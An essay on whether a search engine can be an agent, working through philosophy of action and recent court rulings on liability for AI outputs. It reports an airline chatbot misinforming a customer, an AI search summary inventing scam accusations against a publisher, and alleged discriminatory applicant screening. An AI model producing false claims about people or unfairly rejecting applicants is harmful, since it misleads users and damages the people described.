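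A speed bump is at the lowest level, because it is the same for an ambulance as for a speeding car. The pharmacy engine seems to reach the middle level, because it shows local results for some queries and pictures for others, and would have listed different pharmacies in another town. A ranker trained on clicks goes a little further, because those clicks also change its rule for ordering pages.

The lower boundary of agency is hard to draw, however. Hydrochloric acid dissolves zinc but not gold, so it too behaves differently in different circumstances. Presumably a search engine differs from the acid because it compares many possible results and selects among them. That is a sensible boundary, but it needs an account of what selecting involves, because a coin-sorting machine also selects.

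A more recent scale, in *Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025), classifies AI systems in creative work by their autonomy (how far they can operate without human intervention) and by how much agency people perceive in them. This may be useful for studying collaboration, but it would be a poor guide to influence, because a search ranking whose bias nobody notices would score low on perceived agency even if it changed many minds.

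### Does agency everywhere explain anything?

The obvious objection to the permissive views is that they make agency trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that agency in the very broad causal sense is "virtually everywhere", and that philosophers usually reserve the word for intentional action. If the word also covers soap, calling a search engine an agent tells us almost nothing about it. It doesn't tell us whether the engine is more like ants building a nest or a fire burning a log, because all of them cause changes.

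Hyman replies that nobody has shown what we gain by narrowing the word "agency". Philosophers are free to confine it to beings with intentions, he says, but they could equally confine it to adults, or to men. The comparison is unfair, since having intentions makes a large difference to how we explain what something does. Buckareff (2016), reviewing Hyman's *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, also wonders whether Hyman dismisses intention too quickly, and suggests that even a spider may have some internal state that plays the role intentions play in us.

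Hyman's better reply is that we should first say what action is in general, and then ask what is special about human action. In *Replies to My Critics*, Hyman (2018) separates four dimensions of human agency: physical (causes and events), psychological (desire and intention), intellectual (knowledge and reasons) and ethical (choice and voluntariness). He argues that philosophers traditionally combined them in the idea of the will, and so confused quite different problems. Saying that a search engine has no agency also fails to separate them, because it could mean that the engine causes nothing, wants nothing, knows nothing or chooses nothing. The first claim is plainly false, and the other three need separate arguments.

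Latour, by contrast, uses the word "actor" to stop investigators from deciding in advance that only people matter, so that they find out who or what makes a difference. Epstein and Robertson's ranking experiments are a good example of what such an inquiry can reveal, though running them did not require Latour's vocabulary. His approach seems sound as a rule for research, but it doesn't help explain how a search engine differs from a speed bump, and Latour did not mean it to.

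In the permissive sense, therefore, a search engine acts only as an acid does. This refutes the claim that the engine literally does nothing, but not the position of Rehak, who grants that AI systems show behaviour and denies only that behaviour amounts to agency. To defend the premise that a search engine has no agency, critics need a stricter condition, such as having an intention of one's own. But the stricter the condition, the harder it is to defend their other premise, that only an agent can achieve something practical. If the order of a list can change whom people say they will vote for, it can do so whether or not whatever produced it has intentions.

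## Who found the pharmacy: the user, the engine or the company?

If a biased ranking changes how people vote, we could attribute the change to the engine that produced the list, the company that built the engine, or the voters who did the searching. We could likewise say that the engine, the company or the user found the pharmacy. In 1965 the philosopher Joel Feinberg described how we can count the consequences of a person's deed as part of the deed, and Donald Davidson later argued that this is true only of agents. If Davidson is right, we can test whether the engine is an agent by asking how many of the consequences of what it does count as its own deeds.

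### The switch, the bat and the ball

In Davidson's 1971 essay "Agency", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a man moves his finger and so flicks a switch, which turns on the light, lights the room and alerts a prowler. We can say that the man did all of these things, including alerting the prowler, even if he knew nothing about the prowler. Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can squeeze the description of what the man did down to moving his finger or stretch it out to alerting the prowler.

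Feinberg writes of puffing out an action to include an effect, as if the action itself got longer, but Davidson thinks that only the description changes. Suppose a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, even if the king takes hours to die. So her killing him is the same event as her moving her hand, and "killing" describes that event by one of its results. Davidson concludes that people never do more than move their bodies, and "the rest is up to nature".

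A person is the agent of an effect only if they caused it by doing something intentionally. In another of Davidson's examples, an officer presses a button to ring for tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the ship, because pressing the button was intentional. If a wave had thrown the officer against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but we would not call the officer the agent.

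Davidson then contrasts people with things. Jones swings a bat, the bat hits a ball, and the ball breaks a window. We say that Jones broke the window, as well as that he struck the ball, but we don't say that the bat broke it, although the bat's movement caused the breakage. We do say that the ball broke the window, but Davidson treats this as shorthand for saying that one event, the ball's motion, caused another, the breakage. He therefore takes the accordion effect as a mark of agency. We can test whether an event was an action by asking whether we would credit its effects to a person.

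This test is hard to use on machines, because we seem to attribute later effects to inanimate things too. If a storm brings down a power line and the freezers go off, people complain the next day that the storm spoiled their food. Davidson could call this shorthand as well. But "the storm spoiled the food" sounds as good as "Jones broke the window", so we need a theory of action to decide which of them is shorthand. Davidson himself admits that the test works only in some cases and that it doesn't show what makes the first movement an action.

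### A walk across town

Suppose the first pharmacy on the woman's list has closed early for a holiday, but its owner forgot to change the hours on Google, so the engine lists it as open. She walks across town, finds the door locked and goes home without her medicine.

The accordion effect, by which an action can be redescribed to include its consequences, applies easily to the user. She tapped the first result, and in doing so she chose a closed pharmacy and wasted an hour. Wasting the hour counts as something she did, even though she did not intend it, because she meant to tap the result.

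Many of the same stretches sound natural for the engine. It listed a closed pharmacy, it misled her, and it delayed her by an hour. We can't say that it walked across town, but we couldn't say that of a person who gave her bad directions either. In Davidson's example, Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford. Davidson writes that we certainly would not conclude that Jones shot Clifford, though we may or may not say that Jones killed him. "Shoot" and "walk" describe how somebody brought a result about, so they apply only to the person who did it that way. "Kill" and "delay" describe little more than the result, so they can sometimes also apply to someone who led another person to bring it about. The woman's decision to set off therefore doesn't show that she alone caused the delay.

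A computer mouse is more like Jones's bat, since she would say that it cost her an hour only if it had stopped working.

Whether the engine is more like Jones or more like the ball depends on whether it did anything intentionally. This follows from the standard conception of action. Davidson points out that making a mistake such as a misreading or a miscalculation always involves doing something else intentionally. A misreading, for example, is a reading that falls short of what the reader wanted. If the engine was trying to list open pharmacies, then listing a closed one was its own mistake, and so its own action. If it was not trying to do anything, somebody else made the mistake and the engine only passed it on. We can't use the accordion effect to decide which is true, because it shows how far a deed reaches only once we know that there was a deed.

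The company is a better candidate than the engine on this point, because its staff intentionally built a system to show people opening hours. So if a company can act, this one displayed the wrong hours and wasted an hour of the woman's time, much as the officer sank the *Bismarck*. The owner may also be partly responsible for the lost hour, but forgetting to update a listing is an omission, which Alvarez and Hyman would not count as an action.

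These candidates do not exclude one another. If Jones caused Clifford's death by way of Smith, Jones and Smith both caused it, unless we deny that causing carries over from one step to the next. In the same way, the woman and the company may both have caused the lost hour, and when the search goes well they may both have found the pharmacy. The popular argument about search engines tends to move from "the woman did it" to "the engine did not", which follows only if a deed can have just one doer. Some philosophers would count the woman and the engine together as one larger agent.

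### Google the engine and Google the firm

"Google found the pharmacy" is ambiguous because "Google" names both a search engine and the firm that runs it. Substituting the name of the parent company, Alphabet, can separate the two meanings. "Alphabet hired a thousand engineers" sounds natural, but "Alphabet found me a pharmacy" sounds strange. People who say that Google found the pharmacy probably mean the engine, though they mean the firm when they say that Google should pay for a mistake.

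The company has a much stronger claim to aims of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent if it forms views about the world, has goals, and acts on both in a reasonably consistent way. They rely partly on cases where a group's view differs from its members' views. Suppose three managers must decide whether to display the hours that shop owners supply. They agree to do so only if the hours are accurate *and* users want them.

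| | Are the hours accurate? | Do users want them? | Should we display them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | yes | yes | yes |
| Second manager | yes | no | no |
| Third manager | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority accepts each condition, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the managers want the firm to be consistent, they can't let the majority decide every question. If they vote only on the two conditions and then do what follows, the firm will display the hours even though two of its three managers think it shouldn't. List and Pettit infer that a group's attitudes are not just a count of its members' attitudes.

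A sceptic can reply that the managers still do all the thinking, and that "the firm's view" is only the outcome of a procedure they agreed on. They may well do all the thinking, but a firm's goals often outlast the people who set them, and we can explain much of what a firm does by those goals without knowing who works there. Unlike the managers, the engine's crawler and ranker have no views to reconcile, though they do have to work together.

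The firm fits Davidson's theory less well than a person does, because it has no body to move. Presumably its actions consist of what its staff do on its behalf, but no employee did anything when the woman's list appeared. On Davidson's account of the queen, the staff had finished their part when they wrote the code and set it running, so the firm's act of misleading the woman was over before she picked up her phone. That is a strange thing to say about a search that happened tonight. It seems more natural to say that the firm acts partly through its running machines, as it does through its staff. The engine's operation would then be part of something an agent does, but the engine would no more be an agent than a queen's hand is.

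### Johnson on what artefacts contribute

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher who works on the ethics of computing, places machines between agents and neutral things. In *Computer Systems* (2006), she begins with a traditional account of moral action, in which a person's beliefs, desires and intention cause their body to move, and the movement has an effect that helps or harms somebody. Computers can meet most of these conditions, since they have internal states that cause outward behaviour, and that behaviour can harm people. But they do not intend anything, and Johnson connects intending with a freedom that human beings have and computers lack.

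A computer may still contribute to an outcome. Johnson argues that designers build a system to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and that it remains ready to do so when they are no longer there. The outcome then depends on the designers' intentions, the system's design and the user's intentions. In the wrong-listing case, the engineers wanted to be helpful, the woman wanted medicine, and the engine used opening hours the owner had typed in. If it had checked those hours against recent visits, she might have stayed at home. For Johnson, this kind of difference makes the engine a *moral entity*, something that matters to how we judge the outcome, but not a moral agent.

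Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a more generous view in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They separate being the source of a good or bad outcome from being morally responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, although nobody thinks the dog understands duty. Floridi and Sanders call such a source a moral agent, as they do some software, and they consider these agents accountable but not responsible. We can correct, isolate or delete a harmful program, but it would make no sense to blame it.

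This dispute is partly about words, since both sides agree that an engine can contribute to harm and that nobody should blame it. They disagree about whether something without intentions can be an agent. The example of the dog doesn't help Floridi and Sanders much here, because a dog tracking a scent seems to want something, if only its reward, and Johnson's objection to computers is that they have no such states. Floridi and Sanders's distinction between accountability and responsibility is more useful than their example.

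Johnson and Keith Miller warned, much as Rehak did, that calling computers autonomous moral agents makes it easier for designers and owners to avoid responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on search engines refers to their "decisions" but avoids this danger because it treats moral accountability as a matter for the companies. The warning is plausible, because an airline once tried to avoid responsibility with a similar argument in a legal dispute.

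### A chatbot, a newspaper notice and a job application

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot on the airline's website, which Jake Moffatt used after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page that said the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and later claimed the reduction, which the airline refused.

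The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and found the argument remarkable. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, it was legally responsible for misinforming the customer, even though the chatbot produced the answer. It had to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

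The Court of Justice of the European Union had attributed a search engine's work to its operator ten years earlier, in *Google Spain* (2014). When people searched for Mario Costeja González by name, Google returned links to two newspaper notices from 1998 about a forced sale of property to recover his social security debts. Google argued that it had no control over the data on other people's pages. The judges answered that finding, indexing, storing and ranking information is itself processing of personal data, separate from the newspaper's. The operator decides why and how this processing is done, which makes it the "controller" in data protection law. They added that a search for a name gives users a structured overview of a person's life that they could hardly have put together otherwise. Google could therefore have to remove links from the results for a name even where the newspaper was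 allowed to keep its pages online.

The High Court of Australia took a narrower view of what a list does in *Google v Defteros* (2022). George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, sued for defamation because a search for his name returned a link to a 2004 newspaper article. In defamation law, people publish a statement if they take part in communicating it to a reader. The judges held by five votes to two that Google had not published the article. The newspaper had written it and put it online, and the searcher had chosen to open it. The link made the article easier to reach but did not encourage anyone to read it. The two dissenting judges thought that Google had taken part by supplying the link in answer to a search.

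The European judges treated a list of links as something Google made, while the Australian majority treated it as help in reaching something the newspaper made. Both can be right, because the European court asked who decides how personal data is processed and the Australian court asked who communicated an article. This is a good reason not to infer a theory of action directly from a judgment. For the woman with the wrong listing, *Google Spain* suggests that the firm made the list, while *Defteros* suggests that her decision to act on it can still matter a great deal.

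In *Mobley v Workday*, the parties disagreed about the word "agent". Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. American laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly handed it their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates.

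Lin contrasted the screening software with spreadsheets and email programs. An employer who sorts applicants with a spreadsheet has already decided how to sort them, but Workday's tools, if the allegations are true, took part in the decision. This is close to the difference between the search engine and the mouse. Yet the agent in Lin's ruling is the company, Workday, not its software. In May 2025 Lin also let Mobley pursue the age discrimination claim together with other applicants over 40. These rulings concern what Mobley may try to prove, not whether anyone discriminated against him.

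### When the engine writes the answer

Google now often places an AI-written summary above its links. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, a regional court in Munich considered summaries that appeared when someone searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. One summary opened with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also connected the publisher with other companies, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it.

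The judges ordered Google not to repeat most of these claims, because they regarded the summary as Google's own statement. The software had reworded and reorganized the search results and, more importantly, had added claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The source listed first, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher. The judges reasoned that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so Google had to answer for what the AI produced. Google objected that readers could follow the links and check. The judges replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if a reader could have discovered that it was false. They compared the summary to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside.

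In one phrase of LG München I, the judges describe the summary as a statement *of Google's*, made *by the AI* that Google offers its users. They evidently saw no conflict between calling the statement Google's and saying that the AI made it.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated simpler functions more leniently. It decided in 2018 that a search engine operator has to act on ordinary links only after somebody reports an obvious violation, because an operator could not check every page in advance and people could hardly use the internet without search engines. It decided in 2013 that autocomplete suggestions are the operator's own, since the operator's program combines the words, but that the operator usually has to step in only after learning of a problem. The Munich judges thought that neither ruling fitted AI summaries, because Google can compare a summary with its sources without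 contacting anyone and people can use the internet without summaries. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the difference as one between retrieval and authorship. Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

Four days after the Munich judgment, a court in Berlin refused to treat AI summaries as Google's own commercial communication. A perfume brand had complained about summaries that named sellers of cheaper "scent twins" and linked to their shops. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges thought that Google only provided the technical framework and that users understand such texts as summaries of other people's websites.

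The two decisions can mostly be reconciled. The Berlin case was mainly about trade marks, and Briffa's *When an AI Search Engine Mentions Your Brand, Who Is Actually Speaking?* points out that using a trade mark requires active conduct and sufficient control over the sign. The summaries also differed. According to SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, the Berlin texts largely stayed within what the ordinary search results contained, whereas the Munich summary made new claims. A court can consistently hold that a company makes the statements its software adds but not the ones its software repeats. The judges do disagree about how people read the summaries. The Munich judges thought that people take a summary as a complete answer, while the Berlin judges thought that people see it as a digest of outside sources. Because this disagreement is about what users believe, a survey could help to settle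 it in a way that a theory of agency could not.

Vetrugno thinks the German courts are converging on the Munich answer, and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reach similar results under different laws. The Berlin ruling makes that conclusion look premature. The Hamm judges have allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may clarify the matter. American law is also unsettled. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. The decision means only that Google has to defend itself.

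### Agents in law

In law, an agent, such as an estate agent, agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. If the agent signs a contract within the agent's authority, the contract binds the principal. The agent also owes the principal loyalty and must not, for example, secretly take money from the other side.

Adrian McCullagh, a legal scholar in Brisbane, denies that software can be an agent in this sense. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) presents his argument that "AI agent" is a label for what a product does, not an accurate legal description. AI systems have no legal personality (the capacity to have rights and duties of one's own), so they cannot give legal consent, take on a duty of loyalty, hold property or bear responsibility. McCullagh draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, which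 classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs go wrong unexpectedly.

Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) sets out the position of Jason Allen and Florian Gamper, who also reject legal personality for AI and hold that liability must in the end fall on human beings or on legal persons such as companies. This stops software from bearing responsibility, but it is not quite McCullagh's claim that software cannot be a legal agent. Allen and Gamper also disagree that AI systems are "mere tools". Their framework has separate headings for "agentivity" and "attribution", so a machine could be quite agent-like while a company remained liable for everything the machine did. They want lawyers to consider how transparent, predictable and closely supervised a system is before choosing between ordinary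 liability for fault, strict liability (which requires no fault) and an outright ban.

McCullagh's reason is good in law, but it doesn't carry over to philosophy. If a parliament gave search engines legal personality, they would go on crawling, indexing and ranking exactly as before. A cat has no legal personality in most countries, yet a cat stalking a bird is a standard example of something that acts.

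### Responsibility without agency, and agency without responsibility

People often have to answer for what somebody else did. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car, the driver's employer may have to pay for the damage, but that doesn't mean the driver did nothing. The same is true of animals. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard to assign responsibility for AI the way medieval English law assigned it for dogs, foxes and wolves. They would classify a system by how dangerous it is and by whether some person or organisation can answer for it.

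New York City's MyCity chatbot, for example, wrongly advised business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips. In this scheme it counts as a Pomeranian, a low-risk dog with a clear owner, and the people behind it have to correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. More dangerous systems under human control are pit bulls. A freely copied model that no single organisation maintains is a fox, and a dangerous system that nobody controls is a wolf. The scheme doesn't require deciding whether the chatbot is an agent, and holding its owner responsible doesn't show that the chatbot didn't act.

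The judges' reasons for holding Google liable also don't show whether the AI has intentions of its own. LG München I notes that the kind of liability it applied does not depend on fault. The judges were also worried about leaving the publisher without a remedy, because no outside website had made the false claims and so there was none to sue. These are sensible grounds for liability, but they would be just as sensible if the AI had intentions, and a firm would be liable for a badly printed leaflet too, which has none.

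The rulings do count against one part of the popular argument, because asking the machine a question did not make its answer the user's work in either case. The Munich summary appeared only because someone typed a query, but the judges did not treat that person as its author. Moffatt had to ask the chatbot a question and then buy the tickets, but Rivers still found that the airline had misinformed Moffatt.

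## Does needing a human user rule out agency?

The courts did not need to decide whether something that depends on a user can be an agent. The popular argument assumes that it can't, and some researchers build the same assumption into their classifications. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) illustrates non-agentic systems with an analytical tool that provides insights only when a person starts it and leaves that person in complete control of the outcome.

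The pharmacy engine only partly fits that description. The woman started the search, but she didn't control which pharmacies appeared. "Depending on a user" is also vague, since it could mean that a tool needs a person to start it, use what it produces, build and maintain it, or give it a goal.

Waiting for a user's request does not rule out agency. A reference librarian waits for a reader's question, works towards the reader's goal and provides only information, yet looking something up for a reader is plainly an action. Nor does working without a user seem to be enough for agency, since few people would call a smoke alarm an agent, even though it needs nobody to set it off.

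| Does it need a person… | Librarian | Smoke alarm | Crawler | Ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to start it? | yes, for each question | no | no | yes, or a program that sends the query |
| to use what it produces? | yes | yes | not directly, since the pages go into the index | yes |
| to build and maintain it? | not in the same sense | yes | yes | yes |
| to give it a goal? | yes, for each question | yes | yes | yes |

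A librarian needs somebody to start each task, and an alarm does not. If needing somebody to start a task ruled out agency, we would have to rank the alarm above the librarian as an agent.

### Waiting for someone to start it

The librarian example shows that an agent can act on request, but not that something which *only* works on request could be an agent. Librarians also do many things that no reader asked for, such as making lunch or applying for a better job, so we already know on other grounds that they are agents.

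A search engine's crawler, however, fetches pages whether or not anyone is searching. But starting without a request doesn't seem to add much agency. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) discuss a light switch that responds to movement, a device similar to the smoke alarm. It starts one of a fixed set of responses when something happens nearby. They treat this as the most basic form of agency and remark that we don't think of such switches as having much of it. They attribute more agency to a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, checks the dust on the floor, and turns itself on and off as the dust level changes. Both devices start by themselves, but the vacuum cleaner ranks higher because it keeps track of its surroundings and adjusts its work to them.

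Computer scientists faced the same problem in the 1990s when they tried to decide which programs to call agents. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails, partly because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody runs it again. But they wonder whether a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month would meet a looser definition from IBM, which requires only some degree of independence.

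A timer like that would save a clerk from pressing a button. The program would still calculate the same wages by the same rule, so it's hard to believe that the timer would turn it into an agent. Franklin and Graesser can deny that it would, because they have a second reason for excluding the program. What it prints doesn't normally affect what it senses later, and a timer wouldn't change that.

The user need not be human either. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, now send queries to search engines. Suppose the woman asks one of them to have her medicine delivered. It searches for "pharmacy open now", finds that the first pharmacy doesn't deliver, tries different search terms and places an order with another. The engine matches and ranks the pages just as it would for her. If needing a *human* user deprived the engine of agency, it would implausibly gain agency whenever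 a program sent the query.

A defender of the argument could reply that a human still started the process, because the woman asked for the medicine. That's true, but someone also starts the process when a librarian answers a question or a courier delivers a parcel.

### An answer that someone else has to use

The woman also had to read the list and walk to the pharmacy. According to Franklin and Graesser, an agent doesn't need anyone else to interpret or use its output. Chai and Railton similarly note that people don't usually count programs that recognise handwritten digits, label photographs or predict the structure of proteins as agents, because these programs take no actions other than predicting and categorising. A ranker is rather like them, since it estimates which pages suit a query.

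Producing information is often an action. A botanist who spends the day labelling specimens has acted, even if the labels stay in a drawer. A lookout who shouts a warning acts even if nobody on deck hears, although the warning succeeds only if the crew responds. So needing someone to use its output limits what a thing can achieve but doesn't settle whether it acts. Programs that label photographs may well not be agents, but the reason can't simply be that they produce only labels.

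### Built, fed and repaired by people

Every search engine needs people to write its code, replace its broken servers and pay for its electricity. Johnson and Miller, quoted in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popa, 2021), wrote that computer systems are always "tethered" to human beings. They meant this tether to include the social processes by which people design, deploy and keep using a system.

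A search engine does depend on human users, but guide dogs also depend on people, who breed them, train them for months, feed them and take them to the vet. A guide dog that stops at a kerb still acts. Newborn babies and patients on dialysis need other people and machines to stay alive, and nobody thinks that a patient loses the capacity to act when the machine is switched on. Some theorists hold that an agent must keep itself going, as living things do, but even they can allow that it gets help, as long as it contributes something to its own survival.

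So the three kinds of dependence considered so far don't rule out agency. The remaining kind is dependence on people for a goal, which is closely connected with what "practical" means.

### What counts as practical

The argument's conclusion, that a search engine achieves nothing practical, is false if "practical" means *changing the world*. The engine changed what was on the woman's screen, and in Epstein and Robertson's experiments the order of search results changed whom people said they would vote for.

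Something can also be practical because it *serves somebody's end*. The list did that by helping the woman get her medicine. On the night when the opening hours were wrong, she lost an hour and went home without her medicine, so a correct list was worth at least that much to her. This is a reply to a critic who might object that the engine gave her only information and that she did everything practical herself. Umbrellas and door keys also serve people's ends, and they have no agency. In both senses, then, the premise that only an agent can achieve something practical is false.

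Philosophers use the word in a third sense, for *reasoning that concludes in action*. This sense goes back to Aristotle's *De Motu Animalium*, a short treatise on how the soul moves the body, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) explains. In *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, Aristotle asks why thought sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. Reasoning about the unchanging objects of science ends in seeing a truth, while practical reasoning ends in doing something. For example, a man thinks that every man ought to walk and that he is a man, and he immediately walks.

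Elizabeth Anscombe, one of the founders of the modern philosophy of action, illustrated the difference with two lists. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If either list doesn't match the basket, the shopper corrects his by changing what is in the basket, while the detective changes the list itself. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*.

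A search engine's index is like the detective's list. If a pharmacy changes its hours, the crawler's next visit may correct the index, but the engine does nothing to the pharmacy. The woman, by contrast, reasoned practically. She needed medicine and this pharmacy was open, so she walked there. The engine supplied the information that the pharmacy was open. It would have supplied the same list to a student counting late-night pharmacies for a survey, with no intention of visiting any.

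Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle meant that the conclusion of practical reasoning *is* an action. Casanova (2009), in *De Motu Animalium and Practical Syllogism Revisited*, argues against Anscombe and others that the treatise does not support this reading, and that practical reasoning concludes in a judgement. If so, a process that ends in words could still be practical reasoning, since "Go to the first pharmacy" might express such a judgement. But a list of three open pharmacies doesn't express a judgement about where to go, so the search engine doesn't reach a practical conclusion on either reading.

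The engine resembles the shopper in one respect. When the results don't match the query, the error is in the results, and it would be absurd to correct the query to suit them. The query works a little like a shopping list, with the results as the basket. But the woman wrote the query, much as a customer writes a list for a delivery service.

We can reach the same point with Anscombe's question "Why?". If we kept asking the woman why she was typing, she could say that she wanted to find a pharmacy, then that she wanted medicine, and finally that she wanted to feel better. Thompson notes that such answers reverse the order of the reasoning, which starts from the end and works back to the means. If we ask why the engine put one pharmacy first, we can at first cite its distance and reviews. But if we ask why those should count, the natural answer is that Google's engineers wanted them to.

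In this third sense, only an agent can achieve something practical, almost by definition. But then the argument shows at most that the engine does not reason its way to an action. The engine may still have changed the woman's evening and served her purpose. Most people will take the claim that a search engine achieves "nothing practical" to mean that it makes no useful difference, which is false.

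### A thermostat on a web page

Perhaps a search engine would be an agent if it acted on its answers instead of showing them to somebody. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing set of services in which agency is optional. Internet search is one of his examples. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in a forum summary of the report, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. He says that services can be agents if an agent is just a system that takes actions in the real world, so calling something a service doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

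One reader, commenting on the summary, compares Google Maps with a thermostat. Google Maps searches for the best route and can plan around obstacles on its map, yet people think of it as a tool. A thermostat is much simpler, but it measures the temperature of an actual room and directly controls a heater, and it seems more like an agent. The reader then imagines a website where people type in their thermostat's state and see the right setting for the heater. The site performs the same calculation as the thermostat but doesn't seem like an agent.

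Suppose the rule is to turn the heater on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. A man sits in the room with his phone, reads a thermometer every minute, types the number into the page and follows the instruction it displays. He has taken over the work of the sensor and the switch, and the room stays at about 20 degrees, as it did before.

Replacing a thermostat's wire with a man who reads a web page and turns the heating switch changes the system as a whole. He can get bored, notice an open window or decide that heating costs too much, so the temperature now depends partly on what he wants. But the web page itself hasn't changed. If a robotic arm read the screen and turned the switch instead, the page would be part of an ordinary thermostat again without any change to its code.

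Anyone who thinks that agency depends only on a thing's inner workings should therefore classify the thermostat's controller and the page the same way, but someone who thinks it also depends on the thing's connections can treat them differently. Franklin and Graesser take the second view. They say that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark, even though the robot itself hasn't changed. They accept that a thermostat is an agent, at the very bottom of the scale. By their definition, the web page would normally not be an agent, because what it displays doesn't affect what it receives next.

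With an obedient user, though, the page's output does affect its later input. When the page displays "on", the user turns on the heater, the room warms up, and the next temperature he types is higher. This definition requires the output to come back as input, and a person can carry it back as well as a wire can.

Users complete the same kind of loop for a click-trained ranker, but not for a fixed one. This counts in favour of calling the click-trained ranker an agent, but only slightly, because a thermostat has such a loop too, and Franklin and Graesser say that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful as it stands.

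So sending the output through a person can matter, but only because people have their own purposes and may not pass the output on. The dependence argument is strongest when it is about those purposes.

### Whose goal is it?

A critic can accept that crawlers run without queries and that programs can be users, but still argue that a search engine only serves someone else's goals. Popa defends a similar view about AI in general. In her main example, an app monitors a patient's mental health. When the signs are unclear, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient to seek help. Popa thinks we can't explain this just by describing how the software works, and that we also have to refer to the designers' goal of encouraging people to seek help.

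The app may set itself smaller goals, but these serve the goal that people gave it. Popa would say the same of artificial organisms that could reproduce. Scientists might design them to reproduce because this was cheaper than building every generation, and the offspring would then exist for the sake of the research project. Animals are different, in Popa's view, because we can attribute the goals of survival and reproduction to them even if they can't represent these goals.

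The pharmacy engine fits this account well, but its engineers' goals can conflict with its user's. For example, Google may leave out a link that the searcher wanted to see because a court has ordered its removal. So the engine is not purely the user's instrument, but when it departs from the user's goal, it serves someone else's.

Popa allows, however, that AI systems perform actions and have agency in a minimal sense. She denies only that they are morally responsible. In her view, acting for one's own goals belongs to more advanced agency, such as that of human adults. She also limits minimal agency to systems with fairly advanced abilities, such as learning to handle situations that their designers did not describe in advance. A ranker with fixed, hand-set weights might not qualify, though one trained on clicks comes closer.

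Popa argues against treating such systems as mere artefacts. A hammer's use is obvious from its shape, but a machine-learning system works through a long and partly unintelligible process, so we have to mention its goals to explain what it does. This is a good reason to ask about goals but a weaker reason to speak of agency, since an antique clock isn't an agent just because nobody can understand its mechanism.

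Franklin and Graesser are more permissive about goals. They require an agent to pursue its "own agenda", but they explicitly include goals that another agent designed into it. For them, a goal is a system's own if it is built into the way the system works. For Popa, it also matters who set the goal and whose interests it serves.

Human agents often pursue goals that other people set. A pharmacy assistant restocks the shelves because the manager said to, and a soldier guards a bridge that a general chose. Nobody infers from this that they don't act. Chai and Railton describe a similar case with driverless taxis, where the passenger chooses the destination and the car has to work out how to get there and avoid accidents.

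The critic can fairly reply that soldiers obey orders for reasons of their own, such as pay, loyalty or fear of punishment, and that they can desert. A search engine has no further purpose in ranking pages. So the example of the soldier shows that an agent can take on an assigned goal, but not that a thing with *only* assigned goals can be an agent.

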